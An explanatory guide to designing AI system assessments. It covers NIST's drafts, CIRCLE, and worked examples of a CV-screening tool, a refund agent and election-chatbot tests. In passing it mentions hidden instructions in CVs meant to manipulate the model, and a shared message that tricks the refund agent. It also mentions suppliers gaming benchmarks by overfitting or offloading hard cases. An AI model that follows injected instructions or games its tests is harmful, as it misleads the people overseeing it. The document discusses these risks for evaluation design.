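# Designing an Assessment of an AI System: Risks, Nearness to Deployment, Assessors and Resources

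## What an assessment plan has to define

An assessment of an AI system is an organised effort to gather and judge evidence for a stated decision, such as whether to release the system, buy it, restrict it or withdraw it. Developers, buyers, regulators and independent testers all carry out assessments, usually by combining several tests. Before any testing starts, the assessors write an assessment plan that defines six things: the purpose of the assessment, its scope, the requirements the system has to meet, the guidance for those who test and judge, the methods, and the resources.

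Suppose a software company has built a tool that screens job applications. A language model scores each CV, and recruiters see the highest-scoring applicants first. The company's product manager, who has to decide whether to put a new version on sale, wants to know whether it works for hundreds of different employers and whether applicants can cheat by hiding instructions to the model in white text on a white page. The head of recruitment at a hospital group, who has to decide whether to buy the tool, wants to know whether it finds good nurses among his hospitals' applicants when his overstretched staff act on its scores. An assessment could answer all of the product manager's questions without helping to answer his.

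### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People who assess AI systems use these four words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, set out to separate them in July 2025. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline for a future standard. A "zero draft" is a text that the agency prepares with public comment and then hands to the private committees that write standards. Its definitions, shortened and applied to the hiring tool, come to this:

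| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The umbrella term: finding out whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria, by a documented method | The hospital group compares three vendors' tools to find the best one for its needs |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification that the builders worked from | The developer checks that the tool handles all four languages in its specification |
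| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of a particular intended use | The hospital group checks that the tool finds suitable nurses among its own applicants |
| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring a defined characteristic by a fixed, repeatable procedure | An assessor runs 500 old applications through the tool and counts the correct scores |

Validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of how the tool will be used and of the organisation using it. The product manager therefore has to learn how the hospitals hire before she can validate her tool for them, though she can verify it without that knowledge. Testing is only one of many evaluation methods. An assessor can also evaluate the tool by interviewing recruiters about how they read the scores.

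None of this is settled yet. NIST took comments on the outline until September 2025 and still listed the testing standard as a draft outline on 30 July 2026, by which time its companion draft on documentation had reached a full public text. In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, says staff are still turning the outline and the feedback into concrete text. NIST has also set up a task group for the draft within its AI Consortium, and it invites comment on the same four terms in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft on customised assessments. ISO, the international standards body, has already published a specification for choosing suitable test practices based on an AI system's risks (ISO, 2025), and has a companion part on verification and validation in draft (ISO, 2026).

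### The model and the system

The hiring tool contains a model, the trained network that turns text into scores. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, interface and users. In this case, the system includes the prompt listing what the employer wants, the software that extracts text from CVs, the permission to write to the applicant database, and the recruiter, who may read only the top twenty names.

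According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations look at isolated prompts and responses, and their scores often fail to predict how a deployed system performs, because safety depends on who is using it and what for. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise a system, adds that a model behaving acceptably by itself can overstep its authority once developers give it tools, permissions and untrusted inputs. The CV with hidden text is one such input. A bare model that reads it can at worst produce a wrong score, but a system that can edit the database might change another applicant's record.

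*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) accepts that properties of the model are worth measuring, but argues that these measurements do not by themselves reveal whether a deployed system shows its uncertainty appropriately or stays within the lines of authority in the workplace around it. The argument concerns what conclusions the evidence logically supports, so it would hold even if model scores happened to predict deployed behaviour quite well in some field.

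*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for measuring cognitive abilities in AI, recommends evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledges that free access to every tool makes scores harder to interpret. If the hiring tool can look an applicant up online, a good score doesn't show that it can read a CV. Any people it is compared with should then have the same tools. The proposal uses tests of separate abilities to help explain failures and tests of real workflows to inform decisions about deployment. The product manager needs both kinds of test, but the head of recruitment can mostly do without the tests of separate abilities.

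There is also the practical problem that neither of the two people in the example can assess the whole system alone. NIST traces this to the AI supply chain. A developer has deep insight into the model but seldom knows how resellers and customers will use it, while the customer knows the setting but lacks the technical insight.

### The six elements

An assessment plan has to define its purpose, which is the decision the evidence will inform. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), puts this step first because the reason for an evaluation shapes everything from the choice of benchmark to the scoring and the report. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) sorts the goals of assessment into four: to inform people about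 a system, to evaluate whether it or its safeguards are adequate, to communicate its effects to those concerned, and to change somebody's behaviour. If nobody chooses a purpose, the usual result is a report full of scores that no one can act on. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "decision-ready evidence" for what outsiders such as buyers need instead, namely indicators drawn from watching AI in use that let them judge its value and risks in their own setting. It helps to write down the options as well as the question. The head of recruitment might buy the tool for every hospital, try it in one, or decline, and evidence too weak for the first option may be strong enough for the second.

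The scope states which version of the system, which users and which settings the assessment covers, and what it excludes. The Network's guidance is a good example, since it applies only to automated tests of models and lists what it leaves out, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), tests of agents, and studies of how far a model improves people's performance at a task. Without such a list, readers apply the result to things that were not assessed. NIST gives the example of an organisation that takes "system security" to mean the security of the model. Its findings would not reflect the security of the system, because they would leave out the infrastructure. A thief who cannot fool the hiring model may still be able to copy the database of CVs. The version matters because evaluation results go out of date as the surroundings change and as some systems keep learning.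 If the vendor replaces the model in March, a report from January no longer describes the product on sale.

A requirement states what the system must or must not do, precisely enough for evidence to count for or against it. The Network's guidance uses hiring as its example. One employer may prioritise recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, while another may prioritise precision, the share of the tool's picks who are strong. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are strong. At a lenient setting, the tool passes 300 applicants, 95 of them strong, so recall is 95 per cent and precision is about 32 per cent. At a strict setting, it passes 80, of whom 72 are strong, so recall falls to 72 per cent and precision rises to 90 per cent. A hospital that badly needs nurses wants the lenient setting, while an employer with one recruiter and many applications may want the strict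 one. If the plan says only that the tool must be "accurate", the vendor can wait for the results and quote whichever figure is better.

NIST expects that some requirements can never be turned into testable criteria, and that some heavily debated aims, including certain ethical ones, may remain partly impossible to assess. A plan can still list them and note that the evidence will not settle whether they are met.

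Guidance means the instructions to the people who run the tests and judge the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that many existing frameworks state principles too general to carry out. Their framework supplies interview questions for each group involved with a system, a rubric that grades the system and how it was built against good practice, and a report template. They applied it to a document-tagging tool in a large company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. This is early evidence that assessors can use such materials to find problems. It does not show that two teams would reach the same verdict, and that consistency is the main thing lost when guidance is missing. For example, if two recruiters grade a hiring tool and only one counts a career break against an applicant,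 their grades will differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

Methods are the ways of producing evidence, such as automated benchmarks, red teaming, interviews and trials with real users. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, also includes steps that a hurried team would skip, such as designing the sample, scenarios and task protocols and recruiting test subjects. A team that doesn't specify its methods tends to use whatever benchmark is most readily available. The Network's guidance warns that once testers decide to automate the scoring, they also come under pressure to measure what a machine can score and use it as a proxy for the quality they care about. For example, a program can easily check whether the hiring tool extracted the right dates from a CV, but it is harder to score whether the tool understood an unusual career, which matters more. The guidance recommends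 treating automation as a separate choice and checking the automatic scorer against human judgements on a representative sample.

Resources are people, time, computing, data and access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a sample plan that gives, for each part of the company under audit, the timing, the level of audit, the number of days, the information the auditors must see and the reason for including it. Assessors who do not budget this way discover shortages halfway through and first drop the parts that need the most resources. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures and operating conditions may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start. For example, to calculate a hiring tool's recall, an assessor has to know how many strong candidates the tool turned away. If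 the hospitals keep no record of rejected applicants and never have a person review a sample of them, assessors cannot calculate recall later, however large their budget.

### How the elements constrain one another

In NIST's outline, an organisation's needs determine the objectives and requirements, which in turn drive the evaluation activities. Budgets and technical limits constrain all of them. In practice, a planner revises the plan several times, because changing one element usually means another no longer works.

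Suppose the hospitals require that the tool mangle fewer than 1 in 100 applications. If assessors check applications drawn at random and find no failures, they need 299 of them to claim this with 95 per cent confidence. (If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 clean results in a row would be 0.99 to the power 299, just under 5 per cent.) If the hospitals require fewer than 1 in 1,000, the number rises to 2,995. At five minutes of human checking per application, the work goes from about 25 hours to about 250. The planner can find more people, automate the checking and accept that this will miss some failures, or ask the hospitals whether they need the stricter figure.

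A wider scope also requires more testing. If the hospitals want the 1-in-100 claim to hold separately for each combination of four languages and six kinds of job, the assessment has to cover 7,176 applications across 24 combinations. NIST calls this a combinatorial explosion. Because resources are finite, it recommends that organisations set priorities by risk and record why they ranked one objective above another.

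Limited access rules out some methods. A buyer who can reach the tool only through its web page can try it on old applications and watch recruiters use it, but cannot inspect the training data or read the hidden instructions. Kim and colleagues note that outside assessors may lack critical data, while insiders may have a conflict of interest. The choice of assessor therefore partly determines which methods can be used. It also limits which requirements are worth including, since an assessor who cannot see the training data cannot check a requirement about it.

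The Network's document asks testers to score outputs by the same criteria whenever they compare systems, but how far they should standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts suit a test of whether one prompt works better for a given model. To find the most that each model can do, testers may need to tailor the prompt, because a badly suited prompt provides little evidence of ability.

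Some conflicts can't be fully resolved. The head of recruitment cares whether his recruiters are satisfied with the tool. An assessor can break satisfaction down into measurable parts, such as time per application and the number of overridden scores. Another assessor could repeat that result, but it may not show whether the recruiters are satisfied. The alternative is to ask the recruiters directly, which NIST expects to cost more and to give less precise answers.

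### Why there is no single test

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Frase, 2023), a research agenda from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that no single test can serve every AI system. AI systems differ in what they do, what they produce, and the tools and data used to build them, so assessing them requires different metrics, procedures and resources. Its examples include a program that diagnoses faulty vehicles, one that screens job applicants, and systems that assist decision-makers at the highest levels of government. Assessments also serve different audiences. Developers want to find risks in time to reduce them, end-users want to be informed consumers, policymakers need to know where to direct action and money, and oversight bodies need to check that others follow the rules. The agenda proposes research but doesn't report any, so it includes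 no trial in which a common test failed. Its argument rests on the variety of AI systems, which has grown since 2023.

NIST, as a writer of standards, takes the same position. Its outline offers a framework and toolkit but no detailed methods, because systems vary so much with context and the field is moving too fast to fix techniques in a standard. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* (a web page that uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI) adds that accuracy, privacy, safety and other characteristics each need their own portfolio of measurements, and that the right way to measure a component can change with the setting.

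Results from customised plans are hard to compare. Kim and colleagues want a standardised process partly for this reason, and Frase also looks for assessment processes general enough to adapt to many systems and specific enough to guide action. NIST continues to pursue shared tests too, and in the summer of 2026 it launched a voluntary programme that runs models on common blind data. But the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results from a small set of tasks, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A common test like this could help the hospital group draw up a shortlist of vendors, but it would not be enough to decide whether to use any vendor's system on the group's own applicants.

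Assessment plans differ largely because of three influences. The first is the choice of risks. Assessors worried about hidden instructions in CVs will use red teaming, while those worried about unfair rejection will compare results statistically across a large sample of applicants. The second is how close the system is to deployment. A prototype has no recruiters to observe, and a careless test of a tool already in use could harm real applicants. The third is the assessors' own preferences. Given the same tool and budget, an engineer may choose a benchmark and a recruiter may ask to sit beside a colleague for a week, and these methods will produce different evidence.

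## Turning a decision into requirements that can be tested

Assessors cannot test a decision such as whether to buy a tool, so the plan has to connect the decision to narrower statements about the tool's behavior that they can test. The decision rests on a claim about a construct, which is a quality of the system, such as reliability or fairness, that nobody can observe directly. The assessors therefore choose indicators that they can observe. A requirement sets the values that the indicators must reach and the population of cases on which they must reach them. A pass rule, fixed before testing, sets the result that counts as meeting the requirement.

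Suppose an online shoe shop has built a customer-service agent, a language model that chats with customers, looks up their orders and sends refunds through the shop's payment software. A member of staff now approves every refund, and the head of customer service wants to know whether she can drop that approval for refunds of up to £200.

| Step | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the agent pay refunds of up to £200 alone, lower the limit to £50, or keep staff approval |
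| Claim | The agent pays customers what the shop's refund policy gives them, and seldom pays anyone else |
| Construct | Compliance with the refund policy |
| Indicator | The sum that left the shop's account, compared with the sum due under the policy |
| Requirement | Among ordinary requests from customers who are owed nothing, the agent pays fewer than 2 per cent |
| Pass rule | At most 12 wrongful payments in 1,000 such requests, drawn at random |

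### Working down the chain

A hurried team tends to skip the claim and start with whatever data it has. The shoe shop already asks customers to rate each chat, so it could compare the agent's ratings with those of its staff. Writing the claim down first makes it obvious that this comparison isn't enough to test the claim, because an agent that refunded everybody would get excellent ratings.

The construct also needs work before anyone can measure it. *CIRCLE* separates this work into two steps, first defining the concept and its dimensions, then linking it to indicators and scores. For example, the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days, but a customer might write on day 31 because the parcel came late. If two experienced employees would decide that case differently, nobody can mark the agent's decision right or wrong. The shop has to settle such cases, or exclude them and disclose that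 it did so.

A broad word such as "reliable" can cover several qualities. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on another NIST draft, divide reliability into four dimensions, including consistency, and draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial control. An agent could decide 98 per cent of requests correctly and still be inconsistent, if it gives one customer money for a torn shoe in the morning and refuses another with the same tear in the afternoon. A requirement that the agent be "reliable" does not specify whether that inconsistency matters.

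The payment record is a better indicator than the agent's messages to the customer, because an agent can write that the money is on its way without having sent any.

The 2 per cent is based on how much wrong refunds would cost the shop. Say the shop gets 20,000 refund requests a month, 4,000 of them from people who are owed nothing, and the average request is for £50. If the agent pays 2 per cent of those 4,000, it makes 80 wrong payments and the shop loses £4,000 a month. Staff approval costs the shop £15,000. The head of customer service decides she can accept a loss of £4,000, though another manager could choose a different figure from the same facts.

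An agent that refused every request would meet this requirement, so the plan needs a second one, that the agent refuse or underpay fewer than 5 per cent of the customers who are owed money. This limit is looser because these customers can appeal to a person, but appeals take staff time. 5 per cent of 16,000 is 800 appeals a month, which would take 80 hours at six minutes each. The agent passes this second test if it makes at most 38 such errors in 1,000 requests, and it has to pass both tests.

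The limit is 12 wrongful payments in 1,000, rather than the 20 that 2 per cent would suggest, because the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 2 per cent would make 20 errors or fewer more than half the time, so a limit of 20 would often pass an agent that doesn't meet the requirement. It would make 12 or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time. However, the stricter limit would also fail a good agent, with a true rate of 1 per cent, about one time in five. With a larger sample, the limit could be set so that both kinds of wrong result are less likely.

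In full, the first requirement covers chat requests in English, about orders of up to £200 from the past year, from customers who are owed nothing under the policy. The result applies only within those limits. For example, the shop's records contain few people who have practised tricking a language model, so a pass is no evidence about how the system handles them, and the plan needs a separate requirement for attackers. The pass rule also needs a date to show that it was set before the test. If the head of customer service sees 15 wrongful payments before she chooses the limit, she will be tempted to accept 15.

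### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST's draft on customised assessments, published in August 2026, turns this kind of reasoning into a four-stage method. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the stages from a risk consultant's standpoint. An organisation first states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them ("articulate and organise"). It then works out what to measure and how ("define and construct"), takes the measurements ("apply and measure"), and interprets them for the people who have to decide ("synthesise and interrogate"). In the shoe shop's case, the decision and the claim belong to the first stage, and everything from the construct to the pass rule belongs to the second.

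The method produces a TEVV-Athlon, which NIST describes as an assessment that tests a system through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes an example and practical guidance on running one. For the refund agent, one Event might be a replay of old requests, and another an afternoon in which staff try to trick the agent into making wrongful payments. The Tools might include software that compares payments with the policy and a questionnaire for customers. Wrongful payments, wrongful refusals and customers' understanding of the decision could each be a Block. Several Events can provide data on the same Block. Here, the replay and the staff exercise both produce data on wrongful payments, so the shop can check whether the results agree.

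The draft sets no standard tests that every system must pass. Marks approves, having seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. But a vendor that writes its own objectives can choose ones its product already meets and still follow all four stages faithfully, so a buyer has to check the objectives in the report before the scores.

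It is also early to judge the method. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026 and asked basic questions, including whether the framework suits new kinds of AI system and which evaluation activities it does not cover adequately.

### Starting from people's concerns

NIST's method starts from the organisation's objectives, while *CIRCLE* starts from the concerns of people outside the technical team, such as teachers, managers and the communities a system affects, and gives them a formal place in the plan. Its name comes from its six stages: contextualise, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses.

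*CIRCLE* follows one concern through the stages, using the example of a school considering a chatbot for its classrooms. Evaluators use workshops or interviews to ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they expect and fear. One fear is that teachers and students will let the chatbot make judgements that they should make themselves. The evaluators name this construct "over-reliance" and record it in a context brief, along with the system's purpose, the rules that apply to it and the stakes for those affected.

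In the next document, the Evaluation Design Plan, the evaluators narrow the construct to observable changes in how people review content and defer decisions. They decide what evidence would show whether the system meets expectations, how to collect and track it, and what equipment and organisation the evaluation needs. Specialists in ethics, law and privacy help write the plan. One resulting indicator is how often a teacher checks AI-generated quizzes against the required learning outcomes. Evaluators can trace this through chat transcripts, students' quiz results and records of what the teacher did next.

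In the shoe shop, a *CIRCLE* team would probably find that the head of customer service's list was incomplete. Her staff might worry that once the agent takes the simple requests, they will spend all day with angry customers, or that new colleagues will never learn to judge hard cases. Neither problem shows up in payment records. *CIRCLE* calls such changes in people's work secondary effects, while primary effects are those that show in a system's immediate output. It also recommends recruiting people who do not use AI, since a system can affect them too. For the shop, these would be customers who refuse to chat with a machine and wait to be served by telephone.

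The last step of the chain, setting a pass rule, is disputed. *CIRCLE* proposes moving validation away from compliance with preset criteria and towards what happens when people use a system, and a pass rule is a preset criterion. The classroom example therefore ends with indicators but no limits, and doesn't settle whether teachers who leave three quizzes in ten unchecked are over-relying on the system. The school still has to decide whether to buy, so somebody will eventually have to set a limit, and a limit set after the results are in is easy to adjust to fit them. But a team that sets its rule before watching anybody use the system may base it on the wrong behaviour. One solution is to run a small exploratory trial, use the findings to set the pass rule, and then test on new participants. *CIRCLE* allows such changes, provided that the evaluators document every departure from the plan.

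*CIRCLE* acknowledges that this approach is slower than running automated tests and that many teams could not sustain it alone, so the project behind it is building shared facilities. *Real-World AI Evaluation* describes a "testing sandbox", in which large remote panels carry out tasks with commercial AI systems and report how they used, repurposed or abandoned them, and a "metrics hub" that turns these reports into evidence for decisions. The classroom case illustrates how the steps connect, but it was not a trial and does not show whether schools that follow them make better purchases.

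### How scope changed the answer on voting questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested how well chatbots answer voters' questions. They published very different failure rates, and much of the difference comes from choices about scope.

The largest of these tests covered seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. The nonprofit commissioned the work from Dewey Digital, whose researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the test would resemble what voters type. The questions covered candidates, policies and likely winners as well as how to vote.

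In an October sample of answers on voting logistics, 13.9 per cent were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all questions, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 per cent a clear error or a misleading claim.

An election office might decide to recommend AI services to voters only if fewer than 10 per cent of their answers on voting logistics fail. With the same answers, the services as a group miss this threshold if "fail" means wrong or outdated, but meet it comfortably if it means likely to mislead a voter. The average also doesn't describe any one service well. If outdated answers count as failures, Claude failed on about a third of the voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth, so an office choosing a single service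 needs the separate rates.

The researchers also asked four of the questions in Spanish, for voters in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that 32 per cent of the Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error message or nothing at all, against 14 per cent for the same questions in English. A plan has to define in advance how to count refusals. Suppose 100 people ask a question in Spanish, 32 get no answer and 7 of the other 68 get a wrong one. The error rate among answers is about 10 per cent, but 39 of the 100 people do not get a correct answer.

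Other testers used different criteria for a failed answer. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed without containing one. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer can contain no false statements. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, also counts completeness as part of "accuracy and timeliness", one of four measures that it applied to six models in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026).

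The election office can't answer its question from these figures alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology sorts assessments by their goals, which helps to explain why. A campaigning nonprofit that wants to inform voters and push companies to improve can just publish error rates, but an office that has to accept or reject a service is evaluating adequacy and needs its own rule for what counts as a pass.

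#### Which version of the system?

Researchers who need thousands of answers often query models through a developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own products. Ordinary users see a website or an app, where the company may have added instructions, web search or safeguards. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces. According to VOA, the US international broadcaster, they rated 51 per cent of the answers inaccurate and 40 per cent harmful. Meta objected that the researchers should have used its public product, Meta AI.

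In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, the researchers accepted that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but replied that chatbots and many other services are built on those interfaces. Both sides could be right, because they were defending different claims. Meta's objection is a good one if the claim is that voters who ask Meta AI get accurate answers, since the test left out part of that system. But the interface was the right thing to test for the claim that a developer can safely build a voter guide on the model. Testers who want to make both claims can put the same sample of questions to the interface and the chatbot on the same day and report how far the answers differ.

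The system may also change while the test is running. Google AI began to replace written summaries with lists of links on or around 2 February 2026, during the study for *AI and Elections*, a report from States United, a US group that works to protect elections. The change affected some topics more than others and seemed more pronounced for election questions. A requirement about the accuracy of summaries does not clearly apply to a list of links. The testers could score the two periods separately, but an average of the two would not describe the system as it was in either period.

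All of these tests scored answers. They did not measure whether chatbots cause people to miss their chance to vote, and even a complete and accurate record of the chatbots' answers would not settle that, since many voters check what they read. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) excludes such questions from its scope and assigns them to impact evaluations, which usually involve human subjects and treat the system's help as an intervention whose effect is to be measured. In this case, researchers might give some voters a chatbot and others the official website, then compare how many in each group vote successfully.

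### When a test misses its construct

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, may lack it. *CIRCLE*, citing work that includes a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues on construct validity in language-model benchmarks, argues that evaluations often treat the circumstances of use as noise to eliminate. When those circumstances are removed, a score may no longer reflect the quality that a buyer has in mind.

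Surveys can fail in the same way. Companies commonly estimate the return on their AI investment by asking executives. *CIRCLE* points out that the answers are more likely to reflect what executives expect, or want others to believe, than what has changed in the company's operations.

The refund test could also have a flaw that is harder to notice. Suppose whoever prepared the 1,000 requests tidied them up so that each gives the order number, the date and the fault. Real customers write things like "the blue ones have split". An agent that applies the policy perfectly to the tidy requests might still pay out on the wrong order when it has to work out which shoes a customer means. The test would then measure only how well the agent applies the policy when the facts are clear, but the shop would take the result as evidence that the agent follows the policy in general.

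The shop can check for this before it relies on the score. While staff still approve every refund, the agent can propose a decision on each live request, and the shop can compare the agent's errors with those it made in the test. If the agent proposes wrongful payments in 1 per cent of the test cases and 6 per cent of the live ones, the test cases are too easy or of the wrong kind. Psychologists use the term "criterion validity" for this agreement between a test and an outside outcome. Checking for it is more convincing because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether the test questions look sensible.

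However, NIST describes a trade-off in which a narrower concept makes results easier to repeat but reduces what an assessor can learn from them. Two people will nearly always agree on whether £50 left the account, but less often on whether the agent handled a bereaved customer's request decently, which the shop may care about just as much.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, even a valid measure can stop being valid once it becomes a target. According to Marks, NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft applies the law to AI and warns that a system optimised for a particular benchmark may perform differently in the real world.

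Suppose the shoe shop tells its software supplier that payment depends on the rate of wrongful refunds. The supplier could adjust the agent on the same 1,000 requests until it gets nearly all of them right, without improving on new ones. Or it could have the agent pass every awkward request to a member of staff. Wrongful refunds would almost disappear, but the agent would be of little use. An engineer who tries ten versions and keeps the one with the best score will tend to produce the same problems without intending to cheat.

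NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing, rather than benchmarks alone. For the refund agent, the shop could also measure the share of requests the agent completes without staff, draw fresh cases for the final test, and have someone read a random sample of conversations. An agent that games one of these measures will usually do worse on another.

Adding tests won't expose a misreading of the policy if the same two employees wrote every answer key. It also makes it harder for a good system to pass them all. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51 per cent chance of passing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Averaging the scores avoids this, but then a high rate of completed requests could offset a high rate of wrongful payments, which the head of customer service would never accept. She might instead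 set firm limits on the two kinds of refund error and treat poor results on the other measures as reasons to investigate.

Marks suggests that managers ask four things before relying on a result: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measures, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. These questions help guard against the effect of Goodhart's law because a supplier can't answer them by raising a score.

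### Goals that resist measurement

Some people object to the whole chain because they think certain goals lose their meaning between construct and indicator. They argue that trying to measure these goals does harm, because an organisation will pursue the number and forget the goal. Suppose the shoe shop wants its agent to treat customers with respect. It could count how often the agent apologises or uses the customer's name, but an agent could score perfectly on both and still leave customers feeling unheard.

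NIST accepts much of this and expects some requirements to stay untestable. But it replies that assessors can often still evaluate a system against the abstract concept without breaking it down completely, and that doing so is often worthwhile. They can borrow methods from fields that study complicated human behaviour, such as psychology and anthropology. The shop would interview or survey customers about whether the agent treated them with respect, and let them decide what "respect" means. NIST warns that this approach is expensive and less precise, can narrow the choice of methods, and can make results less valid and reliable. It also warns that interviews can become subjective if the interviewers are careless.

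The reply is a good argument against leaving such goals out of an organisation's assessment. It is a weaker answer to the worry about chasing numbers, because a survey also produces a number. If the shop requires that four customers in five report respectful treatment, it has set another pass rule, and a supplier can raise the figure by making the agent more generous with refunds. Customers' reports can also mislead, because someone whom the agent politely but wrongly refused may not know that the policy supported her claim, and may give the agent the top score for respect.

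The shop can still use what it learns without making it a condition of release. The plan might require someone to interview 30 customers, including some the agent refused, and report their answers alongside the error rates. The head of customer service would then have to read the interviews, make a judgement and write down her reasons. Another manager might read the same interviews and decide differently, which is a disadvantage compared with counting payments.

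## How the choice of risks selects the test method

The shoe shop's plan limits wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals, but has no requirement about the agent showing one customer another customer's address. Assessors find gaps like this by listing what could go wrong before they choose any tests. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into risk identification, which finds possible sources of harm, and risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. These estimates help assessors rank the risks and decide which to test. How each harm comes about then determines what kind of test could detect it.

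### Tracing a path from the system to the harm

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible disaster into a chain of events and estimates the chance of each. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) revised the method for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* because they think testers concentrate too much on a few well-known hazards. In their procedure, assessors work through a four-part catalogue covering the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (what it can reach and act on, such as a payment account), and the people, institutions and environments it could harm.

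For each item, the assessor imagines that characteristic at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and considers what harm becomes possible. The procedure also covers harm that a system does by being good at something. For example, a refund agent might be skilled at persuading customers to accept less than the shop owes them. A test that counted mistakes would detect an agent misreading a date and refusing a valid claim, but it might record the persuasion as good service.

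The assessor then traces each harm as a chain of causes, working forwards from the system or backwards from the damage. Suppose the shoe shop starts from a large loss of money. This could happen if hundreds of people made false claims before staff noticed. They might do so if somebody posted a message online that reliably tricks the agent. The assessor estimates the chance of each step, given the steps before it: 0.8 that such a message exists, 0.5 that somebody finds and shares it within a year, and 0.5 that staff notice too late. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 chance of a large loss by this route.

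Such figures are guesses, so the procedure puts them into broad bands. There are nine levels of likelihood, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds of less than one in a trillion, and six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table converts each pair into a risk level between 0 and 9. The final report card shows the highest level in each group instead of the average, so that many mild scenarios cannot hide a severe one. When several people assess a system, they estimate separately, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified after discussion.

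Breaking the loss into steps also helps the shop choose its tests. Red teamers can search for the message that tricks the agent. Testing the agent can't show whether a stranger would share that message, so for that step the shop has to look at past fraud against similar businesses. It can check the last step with a drill, submitting a burst of false claims and timing how long the staff take to notice.

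Assessors also keep a log of their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. The log matters because the catalogue can't cover everything, and Wisakanto and colleagues chose to examine many risks roughly instead of a few in depth. They built the procedure into a spreadsheet, which was still in its first user tests when they described it. Specialists from high-risk industries reviewed the method and liked it, but nobody has yet shown that two teams using it would rank the same risks in the same order.

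### Ranking risks by interview

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for government agencies, starts with the concerns that the people responsible for a system already have. Its *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) gives interviewers a script with four phases. In the "understand" phase, which comes first, the interviewer asks what problem the system addresses, describes its workflow in three to six steps, and notes where people take part. In the "identify" phase, the interviewee names concerns and picks a reason for each from a list that includes direct observation, official policy and tradition. These reasons later help in deciding whether to spend part of the budget on a concern that rests only on tradition.

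The "discover" phase is meant to raise risks the interviewee has not considered. The interviewer goes through 11 categories, such as "private", "equitable" and "secure", and may describe up to three similar systems and the problems that worried their owners. In the "prioritise" phase, the interviewee cuts the list to about six risks, describes the worst credible result of neglecting each one, rates its severity and likelihood from very low to very high, and says how much risk would be acceptable. The interviewee then repeats the ratings for the system in regular use, because priorities may have changed by then.

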